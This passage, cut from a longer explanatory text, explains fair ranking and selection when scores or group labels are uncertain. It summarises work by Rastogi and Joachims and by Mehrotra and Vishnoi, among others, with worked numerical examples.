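| Rule | Selected from the group with precise scores | Selected from the group with noisy scores |
|---|---|---|
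| Observed score of at least 85 | 9.0% | 20.3% |
| Best estimate of true quality of at least 85 | 4.7% | 0.3% |

More people in the noisy group get high raw scores by luck. At the cut-off, its members' expected true quality is 74.6, against 82 in the other group. If the groups are equally large, requiring equal selection rates would therefore raise the true quality of those selected, even though no scores are biased. A statistically careful institution would instead move each noisy score most of the way back to the mean. *Decision System Engineering* points out that this correction selects too few people from the noisier group when the bar is high. In this example, it selects almost nobody from that group.

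*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2023) addresses this second problem for rankings that decide whose application a person reads first. In the paper's example, a college has 500 places and 12,000 applicants. A model gives 1,000 majority applicants a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each a 10% chance. These probabilities are accurate, so about 200 minority applicants are qualified. But if staff read the applications with the highest probabilities first, they fill the class before reaching any minority applicants.

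Rastogi and Joachims require every prefix of the ranking to contain the same expected fraction of each group's qualified candidates. Their algorithm compares the top remaining candidate in each group and adds whichever keeps the two fractions closer. In their example, a medical trial has four places. Group A has 17 people with detailed test results, group B has 8 people without them, and each group has four eligible people in expectation.

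| First four places filled by | Expected eligible from A | Expected eligible from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Share of the pool | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Equal fraction of the eligible | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

A quota based on group size falls short because the groups differ in size but have the same number of eligible people. FA\*IR also falls short because its target, too, is a share of places. Thompson sampling comes closer on this example, but it ignores groups and can leave a sizeable gap in any one draw.

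With this ranking, the college would have to read about 1,300 applications instead of 556 to find 500 qualified applicants. Reading them also produces data that could make the next model's predictions about the minority less uncertain. Rastogi and Joachims prove that their ranking requires close to the least reading possible at the same level of fairness, and in experiments with synthetic and US census data it reliably kept the fractions close. They assume that whoever reads the applications recognises who is qualified, without error or bias. If nobody checks the candidates afterwards, choosing someone with a 10% chance of being qualified over someone with a 90% chance lowers the quality of the class.

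### When group labels are unreliable

Applying any group constraint also requires knowing who is in which group. People may misreport their group, the law may forbid asking, or a program may infer it from names. In the citation test, for instance, Celis and colleagues inferred scientists' gender from first names and dropped everyone whose name was less than 90% male or female.

Assigning each person to their most likely group can give a badly wrong count of each group. Suppose a list has five people who are each 60% likely to be women and five who are each 10% likely. This method counts five women, but the expected number is only 3.5.

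Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, work with the probabilities instead, assuming that the institution knows each person's chance of belonging to each group and that errors for different people are independent. Even then, the institution can't guarantee that a ranking meets strict limits. If everyone is equally likely to be in either of two groups, the first two people belong to the same group half the time, whatever the ranking. Group proportions are more predictable over longer prefixes of the ranking, so Mehrotra and Vishnoi allow less deviation as the prefix grows. For equal representation, the expected number from each group in the first k places may exceed k/2 by a fraction of roughly 1/√k, which is 50% for four places and 10% for a hundred.

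They prove that a ranking within these relaxed limits will probably come close to meeting the original ones, and that no method can do much better. Finding the best such ranking is NP-hard, but they give an efficient approximation algorithm. In their experiments, its fairest rankings scored 2–10% higher on a standard fairness measure than those of the earlier methods they tested.

Wrong group labels can do more damage than missing ones. *FairSplit* (2026) tests this for classification, using photographs of faces. Ordinary training left a gap of 53 percentage points between the groups' rates of positive decisions. The fair method cut this to 28 points even when 30% of the group labels were missing. The gap was also 28 points with 10% of the labels wrong, but with 30% wrong it was 53 again.

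Sometimes the institution doesn't know which attribute will matter. *Fairness in Ranking: Robustness through Randomization without the Protected Attribute* (2024) takes rankings balanced by age and sex and checks their balance by housing status, which balancing by age and sex doesn't guarantee. It proposes adding random noise to the order so that the result depends less on any one attribute. In its tests with noisy constraints, this approach did well compared with methods that rely on age and sex labels.
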